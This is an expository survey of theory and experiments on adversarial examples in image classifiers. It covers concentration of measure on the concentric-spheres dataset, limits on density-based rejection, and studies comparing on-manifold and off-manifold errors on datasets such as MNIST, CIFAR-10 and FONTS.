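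$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right), \qquad m=\sum_i(\alpha_i-1), \qquad s^2 = 2\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)^2$$

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below v. This approximation is least reliable for very rare events. In the invented example above it gives about 10⁻¹⁸, at least ten million times too high.

Training can even create such errors. In one experiment, a quadratic network started with all its coefficients in the permitted range, so it made no errors. As training continued, the average loss on test points fell, but the worst loss on the sphere rose, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors. Higher confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and the network can gain this confidence while a few coefficients move out of range.

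A classifier can also be extremely accurate while ignoring much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that with n = 2,000, a rule that adds up the squares of only 38 percent of the coordinates can have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a way to fool such a rule without any search. The method starts with a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the coordinates the rule uses until their combined length falls below its threshold, and stretches the ignored coordinates until the total length is 1.3 again. The resulting point is still on the outer sphere, but the rule assigns it to the inner one.

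### Why rare errors are still close

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier on this dataset, the error rate alone limits how far away the errors can be on average. Let E be the set of errors on the inner sphere, μ(E) the fraction of that sphere in E, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest point in E.

If errors cover a fixed area of a sphere, their average distance from points on the sphere is largest when they form a single cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, by which no set of the same area has fewer points within any distance r of it than a cap does. Gilmer and colleagues take this inequality from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.

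How far a cap of area μ(E) extends depends on how the sphere's area is distributed by latitude, taking the cap's centre as the north pole. The sine of a point's latitude is its coordinate along the polar axis. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. When n is large, a single coordinate is nearly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for n = 500. For such small angles, the sine nearly equals the angle in radians, so latitude has nearly the same distribution. In 500 dimensions, 99 percent of the sphere lies within 6.6 degrees of the equator, whichever point is the pole. This is called concentration of measure.

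The edge of the cap is at the latitude t that leaves a share μ(E) of the points to the north:

$$1-\Phi(t\sqrt n) = \mu(E), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt n}$$

On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1 percent of the area reaches only 11.5 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, such a cap reaches 84 degrees, almost to the equator, where nearly all the points are.

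A point at latitude θ outside the cap has to travel t − θ northwards to reach it. The average latitude is 0, so the average trip is t, apart from a tiny correction for the points already inside the cap. For the best possible arrangement of errors,

$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt n}$$

and any other arrangement of the same area brings the errors closer. The proof sketch in the paper multiplies the distance by √2, but the curve that the authors plot against their experiments lacks this factor, and so does the calculation by latitude. (Distance along the surface is slightly longer than straight-line distance, but for the values here the difference is below 1 percent.)

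For n = 500, an error rate of 1 percent limits the average distance to 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million limits it to only 0.23. To double the ReLU network's measured distance from 0.18 to 0.36, a classifier would need an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less. For small error rates, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) is roughly √(2 ln(1/μ(E))), so doubling the distance means reducing the error rate to about its fourth power, for instance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶. The limit is looser in fewer dimensions. With n = 100, an error rate of one in 10 million allows a distance of 0.52.

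The formula gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so real networks could have much closer errors. To see how close networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained a small ReLU network, the quadratic network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, each with five training set sizes and four random starts, for a total of 60 networks. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the distance from 100 searches for the nearest error. The measured distances were always close to the limit for the network's error rate. Some were slightly above it, which can happen because the search doesn't always find the nearest error.

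This comparison leaves out networks that were too accurate for a million random points to reveal their error rate. The ReLU network with a mean distance of 0.18 seems to be further from the ideal. A single cap at that average distance would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, so 10 million test points would have included nearly 300 errors. The network made none, so its errors probably lie in many small patches in different directions.

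### What a density threshold does on the spheres

A surface has no volume, so density on the spheres means probability per unit of surface area. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, give a formula for this density for a version of the dataset. On each sphere, it is the share of the data on that sphere divided by the sphere's area. The density is therefore constant within each sphere but differs between the two, although Gilmer and colleagues describe it as uniform over the whole dataset. In 500 dimensions, the area grows with the 499th power of the radius, so the density on the outer sphere is lower by a factor of about 7 × 10⁵⁶.

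A density rule with perfect knowledge of P can therefore only accept both spheres, reject the outer sphere and with it half of all ordinary inputs, or reject everything. Any threshold that rejects an error also rejects every correctly classified point on the same sphere. An operator who wanted an α of 5 percent would have to reject points at random from among those of equal density.

The density rule is still useful against off-manifold inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found points with lengths above 2 that the ReLU network confidently assigned to the inner sphere. These points have zero density under P, so any threshold above zero rejects them.

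In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) object to the inference that errors on the spheres can't be detected. They study classifiers that model the density of each class and choose the class with the highest density. An attack on such a classifier must find a point where the fitted densities are wrong. If the fitted density of the correct class is too low there and those of the other classes are no higher than usual, the total density is low and a threshold will catch the attack, even though the true density has not changed. The objection is fair when one model supplies both the label and the density. If the operator fits the density model separately, there is less reason to expect its mistakes to coincide with the classifier's.

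Fetaya and colleagues then construct a case in which detection fails even for a nearly perfect model of this kind. The data has two equally common classes. Class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, except for a small share λ₁ inside the ball. Class 1 lies in a shell between radius 2 and 3, except for a much smaller share λ₂ inside the ball. The model has the correct density for class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

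With 500 dimensions, a shell 0.1 thick, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001, an input inside the ball is a thousand times more likely to belong to class 0 than to class 1. But nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so the model puts only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of class 0 inside the ball and confidently chooses class 1 there. These errors make up about 0.05 percent of ordinary inputs. An adversary can reach them from almost any class 0 input, and so from nearly half of all inputs, by moving it inwards by 0.1 or less. Both the model's density and the true density rise along the way because the ball has so little volume. A density rule would therefore reject the correctly classified inputs in the shells before any of the errors.

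Bachmann and colleagues analyse another way in which inputs on the spheres can look ordinary. Moving each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere changes its true label. Nagarajan and Kolter had found in 2019 that a trained network misclassified all of the moved points. If the two spheres are equally common, these points also follow P, so no test that compares them with P can reveal a problem. They are unusual only in being very close to training points, so a rule that rejects inputs for being far from the training data would accept them more readily than ordinary inputs.

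Gilmer and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, on this dataset, there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example" that hints at tampering. They argue that because most errors are close to some correctly classified point, an error that an attacker finds looks like any other. This doesn't rule out a rejector that separates errors from correct answers, whether or not an attacker found them. For example, a quadratic network's errors have too much weight on particular axes, and anyone with the coefficients can check for this.

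A confidence rule might also work fairly well against a search that stops at the first error, because that search ends just past the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is near 50 percent. On ordinary points the ReLU network's average loss was below 10⁻⁹, which implies almost complete confidence, so an operator could set a high confidence threshold and reject very few of them. The longer search keeps raising the loss and could reach errors with high confidence. Gilmer and colleagues did not test a confidence rule against it.

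Rejecting inputs on which plausible classifiers disagree is harder to justify with the available guarantees. An ellipsoid in 500 dimensions has about 125,000 adjustable coefficients, roughly the VC dimension of the quadratic network's class. With a million examples, ε* in the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues is well above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Classifiers without nearby errors

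The theorem applies to classifiers that make some errors, but it doesn't imply that every classifier must make them. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on 50 million different points instead of a fixed million, all 500 coefficients ended up in the permitted range and the network was perfect. The form of the network was the same, so the larger training set made the difference. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that a threshold on the length at 1.15 is also perfect, and remains correct if an adversary moves the input by less than 0.15 in any direction, on or off the sphere. No classifier can tolerate larger moves, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart.

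They also describe how to repair an imperfect classifier by dividing the space into small cells and giving each cell the label that the classifier assigns to most of the data in it. For the spheres, they guarantee that the share of points open to attack is at most twice the original error rate plus a term proportional to the dimension times the size of the adversary's move. In 500 dimensions, that term is small only for very small moves.

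Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, give a method that doesn't rely on knowing the length rule. It uses the fact that distances between random points in high dimensions are nearly constant. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. Linking all training points that are less than 1.49 apart should therefore join the inner points into a single connected group and leave the outer points with no links. A new point then links either to the inner group or to nothing. Garg and colleagues compute numerical features from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes this graph of links, and a simple classifier can predict the label from these features.

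They prove that moving a point by up to (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375 here, leaves its features unchanged for all but a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is compatible with the limit on d(E), which allows a constant distance if the error rate falls exponentially. But their proof doesn't cover 500 dimensions, because it requires every pair of inner training points to be at most √2 + 0.0375 apart, and about 11 percent of pairs are farther apart than that. With 1,000 training points on each sphere, all pairs would probably meet this condition only at around 10,000 dimensions. The method may well work at 500 anyway, since fewer than 1 percent of inner pairs exceed the linking distance.

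Garg and colleagues note that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to inner points than to other outer points, so a nearest-neighbour classifier fails there. The trust score also relies on distances to training examples, so it would tend to be low for correct answers on the outer sphere.

*Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) combines classification and rejection by training a network to predict an input's distance from each class manifold. The method estimates the manifold's local direction from neighbouring training points and creates extra training inputs at known distances from the manifold. The network chooses the class with the smallest predicted distance and can reject the input if that distance is too large. On high-dimensional data based on the concentric spheres, the paper reports that the method was far more robust than a standard classifier and about as robust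 as adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs. The method uses estimated distance instead of density, so an on-manifold error gets past the rejector if the network wrongly predicts a small distance to the other sphere.

### How much the spheres can establish

The adversarial examples found by the search on the sphere refute the general claims that adversarial examples must be off the data manifold or must have low density. The experiments also show that a very low error rate on P does not guarantee that errors are far from typical inputs.

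The spheres can't show how often this happens with natural images, and they are unusually hard for density rules in one respect. Neither sphere has rare regions, so a density rule can't benefit from errors being more common on unusual inputs, as it might with photographs.

On-manifold errors are also easier to search for on a sphere. In 500 dimensions, 499 independent directions run along the surface and only one leaves it, whereas the manifold hypothesis implies that for images most directions leave the manifold. Bachmann and colleagues found that errors on the spheres arise because only an input's length carries information about its label, while the networks tend to rely on its direction. More training data or a larger output bias (a constant in the network's last layer) removed these errors completely, and they conclude that the problem doesn't carry over directly to other datasets.

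The proof that errors must be close depends on the sphere's symmetry. The spread is equally small in every direction, so a cap reaches almost to the equator wherever its pole is. If data vary much more in some directions than in others, errors with the same total probability can be much farther away. Gilmer and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for handwritten digits.

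## Does the sphere result carry over to real images?

P is unknown for natural images, so nobody can prove how far away errors of a given total probability must be. But a single error set that is common enough and far enough away would show that a limit like the sphere's doesn't apply. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a set in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels, or a point in 784 dimensions.

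They built the set by hand. They found the direction in which the training images vary most, made a flat cut at right angles to it with 1 percent of the training images beyond the cut, and counted everything beyond it as an error. On the test images, this set had a μ(E) of 0.01 and a d(E) of 6.59, a large distance given that a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. Its error rate was lower, at 0.007, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3.

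### Why stretched data escape the limit

The principal directions of a dataset are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. If the data are roughly normal along one of them with standard deviation s, a cut across that direction gives

$$d(E) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))$$

On a sphere of radius 1, the standard deviation s is 1/√n in every direction, which gives the limit from the sphere theorem. If 500-dimensional data have the same total variance but 10 percent of it lies along one direction, s in that direction is 0.32 instead of 0.045. With an error rate of 1 percent, the average distance to the nearest error can then be 0.74 instead of 0.10.

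MNIST is stretched in this way, with most of its variance in the first 100 principal directions. When Gilmer and colleagues cut across a direction with little variance, the resulting set had a μ(E) of only 0.0001 and a d(E) of 0.084, making it a hundred times rarer than the first set but nearly 80 times closer.

The ordinary network's error rate therefore doesn't explain why its errors are so close. Gilmer and colleagues cite a network trained on attacked inputs with an error rate of 0.014 and an estimated distance of 5.0. It made twice as many errors as the ordinary network, but they were almost four times as far away. Even if the true distance is somewhat smaller, it seems that robustness on MNIST can improve a great deal without any reduction in test error, whereas the networks trained on the spheres were already close to their limit.

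The hand-built set is not the error set of any trained network. Distances to it are also measured in the whole pixel space, where the nearest point beyond the cut usually won't look like a digit. The nearest actual digit in the set is at least that far away.

Distant errors aren't necessarily easier for a density rule to catch. In normally distributed data with 784 principal directions and the same 1 percent cut, a point beyond the cut is unusual in one direction and ordinary in the other 783, so its density is only slightly lower than average. A density rule with an α of 5 percent would reject only about 7 percent of these errors.

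### Images as the output of a smooth map

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a more realistic model of images. A generator g turns a latent code z into an image g(z). The code is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, as in many image generators. Fawzi and colleagues assume g is smooth, so that similar codes give similar images. In the simplest case, moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

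They define the in-distribution robustness r_in(x) of an image x = g(z) as the distance to the nearest image that g can produce and that the classifier labels differently. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for every classifier

$$\Pr\big[r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) \le \eta\big] \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

The proof applies the isoperimetric argument to latent codes. Among all sets of codes with a given probability, a half-space has the fewest codes within any given distance of it. The codes of images outside one class make up at least half of the total, so most codes in that class must be close to a code outside it.

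With η = 2L, the formula gives 83 percent. If we rescale the images to have the same average length as their codes, that length is about √d. For L = 1, a change of 20 percent of an image's length is then enough for most images when d is 100, and 2 percent is enough when d is 10,000.

The theorem counts any change in the predicted label, even if the new label is correct. A perfect classifier also has to change its answer somewhere between a 3 and an 8, so the theorem doesn't prove that on-manifold adversarial examples exist. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if small changes can't fool people, then natural images can't come from a very smooth map with a very high-dimensional code. A separate generator for each class would avoid the problem, because the combined map can jump between classes.

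Perfect knowledge of the manifold helps only partly. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that it replaces each input with the nearest image g can produce, then labels that image. If changing the original classifier's label requires moving a distance r within the range of g, changing the new classifier's label requires moving at least r/2 in any direction. The modification does not change in-distribution robustness.

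To compute the limit for real datasets, they trained one generator with 100-dimensional codes on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They measured how much they had to change generated images to alter a network's label. The table gives the change that is enough to alter the label for the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a fraction of average image length.

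| Network | Limit for any classifier | Change within the generator's range | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

Within the generator's range, the upper limit on robustness was about 12 to 17 times the networks' measured robustness. Part of this gap may come from the limit itself, which Fawzi and colleagues believe is too high in image space because it relies on a cautious estimate of smoothness. For distances between latent codes, where smoothness doesn't matter, the limit was only about two to six times the measured values.

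For the most vulnerable quarter of images, moving the latent code by less than 0.7 percent of its typical length changed the label. A move of that size changes the code's density by less than a factor of two, while two randomly drawn codes commonly differ in density by factors of thousands. The change would therefore have little effect on a rule that scored images by the density of their codes. But the generators only approximate real photographs, and the theorem's guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse.

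### Measuring concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit from real images without a generator. Let E_ε be the set of all inputs within distance ε of E. For a classifier with an error rate of at least ρ, the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors is at least

$$h(\rho,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E)\ge\rho\}$$

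This is the concentration function of the data. Computing it exactly would require knowing P and searching every possible set, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used training images in place of P and searched only simple shapes.

For attacks that may change each pixel by at most ε, they ranked the training images by distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour and grouped those in the densest areas into clusters. They enclosed each cluster in a box and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They adjusted the share of images they clustered to find the error set that grew least when expanded by ε, and then measured its growth on test images. For attacks limited by straight-line distance, they built the error set from balls centred on training images.

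On MNIST, they found an error set covering 1.35 percent of test images, which grew to 8.28 percent when they included images that pixel changes of up to 0.3 could move into the set. Attacks raised the error rate of an adversarially trained network from 2018 from 1.20 to 10.70 percent, so it was close to the best set they found. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the constructed set grew from 14.22 to 29.21 percent, while attacks raised the corresponding network's error rate from 12.70 to 52.96 percent.

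The search can miss better sets, which would make the gap larger. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore have good reason to conclude that concentration of measure is not the only reason these networks are vulnerable. But their method produces a set, not a classifier, and a learning algorithm might be unable to find a classifier that errs only on that set. The networks they compared are also old, so the gap may be smaller for the best current ones.

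Their construction suits density-based rejection unusually well. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the boxes enclosed the densest 73 percent of training images, so every training image counted as an error was among the other 27 percent. A density rule using the same neighbour distance could reject all of them with an α of at most 27 percent. But an attacker's altered image might lie just outside a box, where the density could be higher.

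Two papers refine the estimate. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses half-spaces, like the cut through MNIST. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers only error sets whose images have sufficiently uncertain labels. This restriction can only raise the estimated minimum, so it could account for part of the gap. It might also be more realistic, since classifiers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous images.

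### When a robust classifier must exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can make it misclassify at most a fraction δ of them. They prove that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class has all but a fraction δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε).

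A classifier assigns each class a region of input space. An input in that region is safe only if it is at least ε from the edge, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, removing an outer layer 0.01 thick leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. For the class to be robustly classified, most of its inputs must lie in that remaining volume.

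Two classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues require separation as well as small volume. Each class k must have a region S_k that contains all but a share δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class can lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. If so, an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists. It assigns label k to everything within ε of S_k, after removing any overlaps.

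The two spheres meet this condition, and classifying inputs by whether their length exceeds a threshold is robust in the way the theorem guarantees. This doesn't conflict with the sphere theorem, which limits only classifiers that make some errors.

The two theories also use the word "concentration" for different things. In the sphere theorem, it means that any set with a noticeable share of the points is close to nearly all of them. Pal and colleagues use it to mean that a class occupies very little volume. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls this second property localization.

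Pal and colleagues note that people recognise images reliably despite small changes, which suggests that natural images are localized. But their theorem gives no general method for finding a robust classifier, and they construct one only for data near a collection of flat subspaces. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a given classifier to be robust on a finite dataset, but the condition does not address whether a robust classifier exists.

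### Real images at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes are localized, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures grouped by which program made them. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal directions and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. If λ stays above zero as the resolution increases, the volume shrinks exponentially with n.

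For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. λ was at least 0.66 in every class and at every resolution tested. These boxes may be too small, because each seed or food class had only 300 to 500 original pictures. The researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 pictures with flips, rotations, crops and similar changes. The measurements also don't show whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

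Even so, the result undermines a 2018 theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which proves that adversarial examples are unavoidable for data spread smoothly enough over the space of possible images. When λ is 0.66, the theorem is informative only if an attacker can make a mean squared change above about 0.21 per pixel value. That is a typical change of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would wreck the picture. Successful attacks typically need a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less.

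The networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks across four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three datasets. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90 percent of the seed pictures it had classified correctly took a mean squared change of 0.00024 at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 0.00004 at 400 × 400. The total length of the change grew from about 1.7 to 4.6, but the larger picture has 39 times as many pixels, so each pixel changed less on average.

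These results leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. A theorem that covers every classifier can't settle this, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

### A limit for one family of networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a result about architecture alone, for untrained convolutional networks with two labels and random weights. For a fixed input x with d values, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step has at least a 95 percent chance of changing the network's label. The step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖/√d is 1.8 percent of the image's length, but the constant depends on the architecture and could be large.

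With high probability, the network's output at x is at most a constant a in absolute value, and its gradient there has length at least C. The gradient also changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x. Moving that far along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign and change the label. The published proof extends this argument from a continuous path to a single step.

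The distance shrinks with the square root of the dimension, as it does on the sphere, but for a different reason. The sphere theorem depends on how the data are distributed and covers every classifier with a given error rate. Daniely and Mehalel assume nothing about the data distribution, but their result covers only networks with a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the layers can widen, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the standard ReLU. Work from 2025 had already proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks with no restriction on width, but at a greater distance, and it gave no way to find them.

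Training can change a network's gradients substantially, so the theorem doesn't establish that trained networks have the same weakness. A random network also hasn't been trained to predict the correct labels, so a changed label isn't necessarily a new error. And the gradient step can leave the data manifold, so a density rule might reject the resulting point. Experiments that search only on the image manifold are needed to find out whether trained networks also make errors there.

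## Experiments on images: adversarial examples on and off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) carried out such a search. They asked whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, and whether an attacker who stays on it can still find errors. The exact manifold of natural images is unknown, so they began with artificial images whose manifold they had defined.

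### Letters with a known manifold

Their dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program takes a letter in one typeface, shifts, shears, scales and rotates it by random amounts, and outputs a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels. Two numbers describe the shift, two the shear, one the size and one the rotation. Each of these six numbers is uniformly distributed within a fixed range. The rotation, for example, can be up to 90 degrees either way. The images of one letter in one typeface therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

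The program is differentiable, so a search can use the gradient of a classifier's loss with respect to the six numbers to adjust them instead of the pixels. The program can produce every image found this way.

For real images, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold. They used handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST; small greyscale images of clothes from Fashion-MNIST; and photographs of celebrities from CelebA, which the classifier sorts into male and female. For each class they trained a separate VAE-GAN, in which an encoder turns an image into a latent code of ten numbers and a decoder turns a code back into an image. A third network learns to distinguish the decoder's images from real ones, which pushes the decoder to produce realistic images. The search then changes each number in the code by at most 0.3.

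The classifiers were mostly small convolutional networks. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, to compare networks of the same design with very different test errors.

### Keeping the true label

An on-manifold adversarial example must keep its true label, so turning a 5 into a 6 doesn't count. Stutz and colleagues define this condition exactly. For an image x with label y, the attacker needs an altered image x̃ for which

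$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x) > p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for all } y'\neq y$$

Here f is the classifier and p(y | x̃) is the true probability of label y given the altered image. The original label must still be the most probable.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, show why this condition matters. They apply it to an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that, on certain data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In their example, the label is 1 or −1, one feature equals the label 90 percent of the time, and another is normally distributed around three times the label. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6. If an input has label 1 but its features are −1 and 3, the attack moves it to −1 and −3, where the label −1 is about 600 million times as likely as 1. A classifier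 that predicts −1 there is therefore correct.

On images, they try to meet the condition by searching with the model of the image's own class. When they used a single model for all classes, some digits turned into other digits, even though they had reduced the maximum change to each code number from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on these images made classifiers slightly less accurate.

A separate model for each class doesn't fully guarantee the condition either. It ensures that an image could have come from that class, but not that the class is its most likely source. FONTS includes both H and I, and an H turned by 90 degrees looks much like an I with serifs, so a few of the errors on FONTS may be on ambiguous images.

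### Ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On FONTS, they measured how far each adversarial example was from the manifold by searching for the six transformation values that gave the closest image, with the letter and typeface fixed. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about as large as the attacker's change. The change was therefore almost at right angles to the manifold.

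On EMNIST, they took the 50 nearest neighbours of each adversarial example and measured its distance to the flat space through the test image and these neighbours. The result was the same. It agrees with the pictures, in which the attack visibly alters background pixels that are constant in all real EMNIST images.

The right angle is less informative than it sounds, because a random change in 784 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any six-dimensional surface. The perpendicular component has about 99.6 percent of the change's length, or about 97 percent for the 50-dimensional space used on EMNIST. The measurements show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but random noise would leave it in the same way and would fool the classifier far less often.

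This distance also separated ordinary adversarial examples from on-manifold ones on EMNIST. It can't be used directly as a detector because, as Stutz and colleagues point out, measuring it requires both the original test image and the altered one, and a detector receives only one image.

### Why leaving the manifold is easy

Suppose a classifier's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image. Moving along the manifold then changes the loss very little, so the gradient has almost no component along it. Any remaining gradient must point off the manifold, and an attack that follows it will leave the manifold. Stutz and colleagues formalize this argument under the assumption that the classifier is correct everywhere nearby on the manifold. The argument therefore explains the direction of ordinary attacks but can't rule out on-manifold errors where the assumption fails.

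Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why training leaves so much room for errors off the manifold. If the data manifold has k dimensions and the input space has d, then d − k independent directions lead away from the manifold. This number is called the codimension. To resist changes of up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout the d-dimensional tube of points within ε of the manifold, but its training data lie only on the k-dimensional manifold itself.

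Adversarial training tries to fill the tube by teaching the network to be right in a ball of radius ε around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that n such balls can cover only a limited share of the tube's volume:

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}} \;\le\; \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^k\, n}{\text{volume of the manifold}}$$

V_m is the volume of the m-dimensional unit ball, and ε must be small enough that the tube doesn't intersect itself. For a fixed number of examples, the limit goes to zero as the codimension grows.

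On a flat manifold with the dimensions of FONTS (k = 6 and d = 784), we can place training examples on a regular grid so that every point of the manifold is within distance 1 of an example. Balls of radius 1 around the examples then cover the manifold, but they cover less than two millionths of the tube of radius 1 around it. A network could therefore be right on the whole manifold and in every ball but wrong almost everywhere else in the tube.

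This is a worst case, because it lets the classifier behave arbitrarily outside the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead assigns each training example a region that extends far in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, where there are no other examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct two parallel flat classes on which a learner that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20. Vulnerability off the manifold thus depends on the learning method as well as on the codimension.

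Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured what trained networks do in the rest of the input space. For each class, they considered all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 90 percent. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and raising the network's confidence until it passed the threshold. Then they estimated the set's dimension with the participation ratio,

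$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and equals the number of directions if it is spread evenly.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent accuracy, the network's sets had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real images of a single class had a ratio of about 10. Another method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's sets and about 20 for real images. The gap was even larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where a standard network's sets had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528.

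If a set fills nearly the whole space, almost any image is close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with better accuracy under attack had confident sets of lower dimension, and that a random noise image was farther from these sets. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had a participation ratio of about 250.

The two measurements are not entirely independent. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise. The participation ratio is then high mainly because the distance is short. The correlation across networks also can't establish that the dimension causes the vulnerability, though the paper's title implies this.

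Nearly all the sampled inputs look like noise to a person, though some samples from a few classes in the most robust networks are recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. A working density rule should reject the noise-like inputs however confident the classifier is, and the huge volume of such inputs is probably the best argument for having the rule. But we can't infer from that volume how many errors lie among images that look natural.

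### Errors on the manifold

When Stutz and colleagues restricted the search to the manifold, they still found errors on all four datasets, though they report that these were significantly harder to find. On FONTS, the altered images were slightly rotated, sheared or resized letters. The changes on the other datasets were also visible and meaningful, such as the removal of the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover. These changes were usually larger in pixel terms than the noise patterns of ordinary attacks, so an attacker who looks for the smallest change will rarely find them.

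As test error fell, the search succeeded on a smaller share of images. Larger training sets reduced test error but barely affected how often ordinary attacks succeeded, unless the network had been adversarially trained. Stutz and colleagues report that ordinary attacks on plain fully connected networks with four hidden layers succeeded almost 100 percent of the time, whatever the test error.

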